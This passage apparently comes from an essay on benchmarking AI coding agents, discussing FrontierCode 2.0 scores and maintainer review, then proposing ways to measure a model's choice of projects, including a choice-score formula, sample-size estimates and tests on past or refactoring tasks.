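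Maintainers' standards can still be debatable. One task in the first version asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was correct, but the change failed because a later edit to `LOG_WARNING` could redirect the first line without the others. A human contributor could fix the problem in a minute after hearing this sensible objection. The agent got zero because it can't respond to the review in this benchmark.

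Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Across the eight models that Cognition compared, scores ranged from 17.7% to 45.5% on the new version, a much wider spread than the 43.9% to 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1. Weaker models may be worse at inferring what maintainers want, but the wider spread could also come from execution, because the new version's reference solutions change 89% more lines of code.

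FrontierCode 2.0 doesn't test how well agents choose goals, because a maintainer has already chosen each task. A change can be good enough to merge even if the time would have been better spent on something else.

### What a test of goal selection still needs

The most direct way to test goal selection would be to have a model choose among projects, then carry out all of them, including the rejected ones, and see which were worth doing.

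Suppose a team has 20 small projects in mind and time for five. A model picks five, and then the same coding agent completes all 20 with the same budget for each. After three months, the team measures how much working time each project saves. The model's score could be

Choice score = (value of its choice − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

If five projects chosen at random would save 50 hours a month on average, the best five would save 110 and the model's five save 80, the model scores 0.5, because 80 is halfway between 50 and 110. The team's managers could choose five projects from the same information, which would give a human score to compare with the model's. Having the same agent carry out all the projects keeps differences in execution from favoring the model's choice or the managers'. Execution can still affect the scores, because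 a valuable project looks worthless if the agent fails to complete it.

A reliable result would take many such decisions. If a model picks the better of two projects 60% of the time, a test needs about 200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the model does better than guessing. With two new projects per pair, that means completing 400. Coding agents could make this practical for changes that take an hour, but probably not for research projects that take six months.

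Using past projects would take fewer resources. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, the LessWrong post about *TastyBench*, suggested asking a model how to solve a problem that people solved only after the model's training ended. For example, an evaluator could take a model whose training stopped just after the release of DiffPure, a defense against attacks on AI models, and ask it for ways to defeat DiffPure. The evaluator would then compare its ideas with DiffAttack, a method that later worked. This measures success more directly than the citation counts in *TastyBench*, but it still treats one historical solution as the right answer. A different attack might have worked just as well, and someone would have to try it to find out.

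The model and the people it is compared with also need enough time and information. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the best model used very little reasoning and had no web search. Few teams would commit to a long project after so little preparation. A fairer test would let both sides read the earlier work, see the team's priorities and run a small trial before choosing.

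Refactoring might be a practical place to start because the choices are small enough for an agent to carry out several alternatives on copies of the same project. An agent could then add the features that the developers added over the following months, and researchers could measure which refactoring made that work easier. Unlike the score in *CodeTaste*, this measure would give a model credit for a useful change that the developers hadn't thought of.
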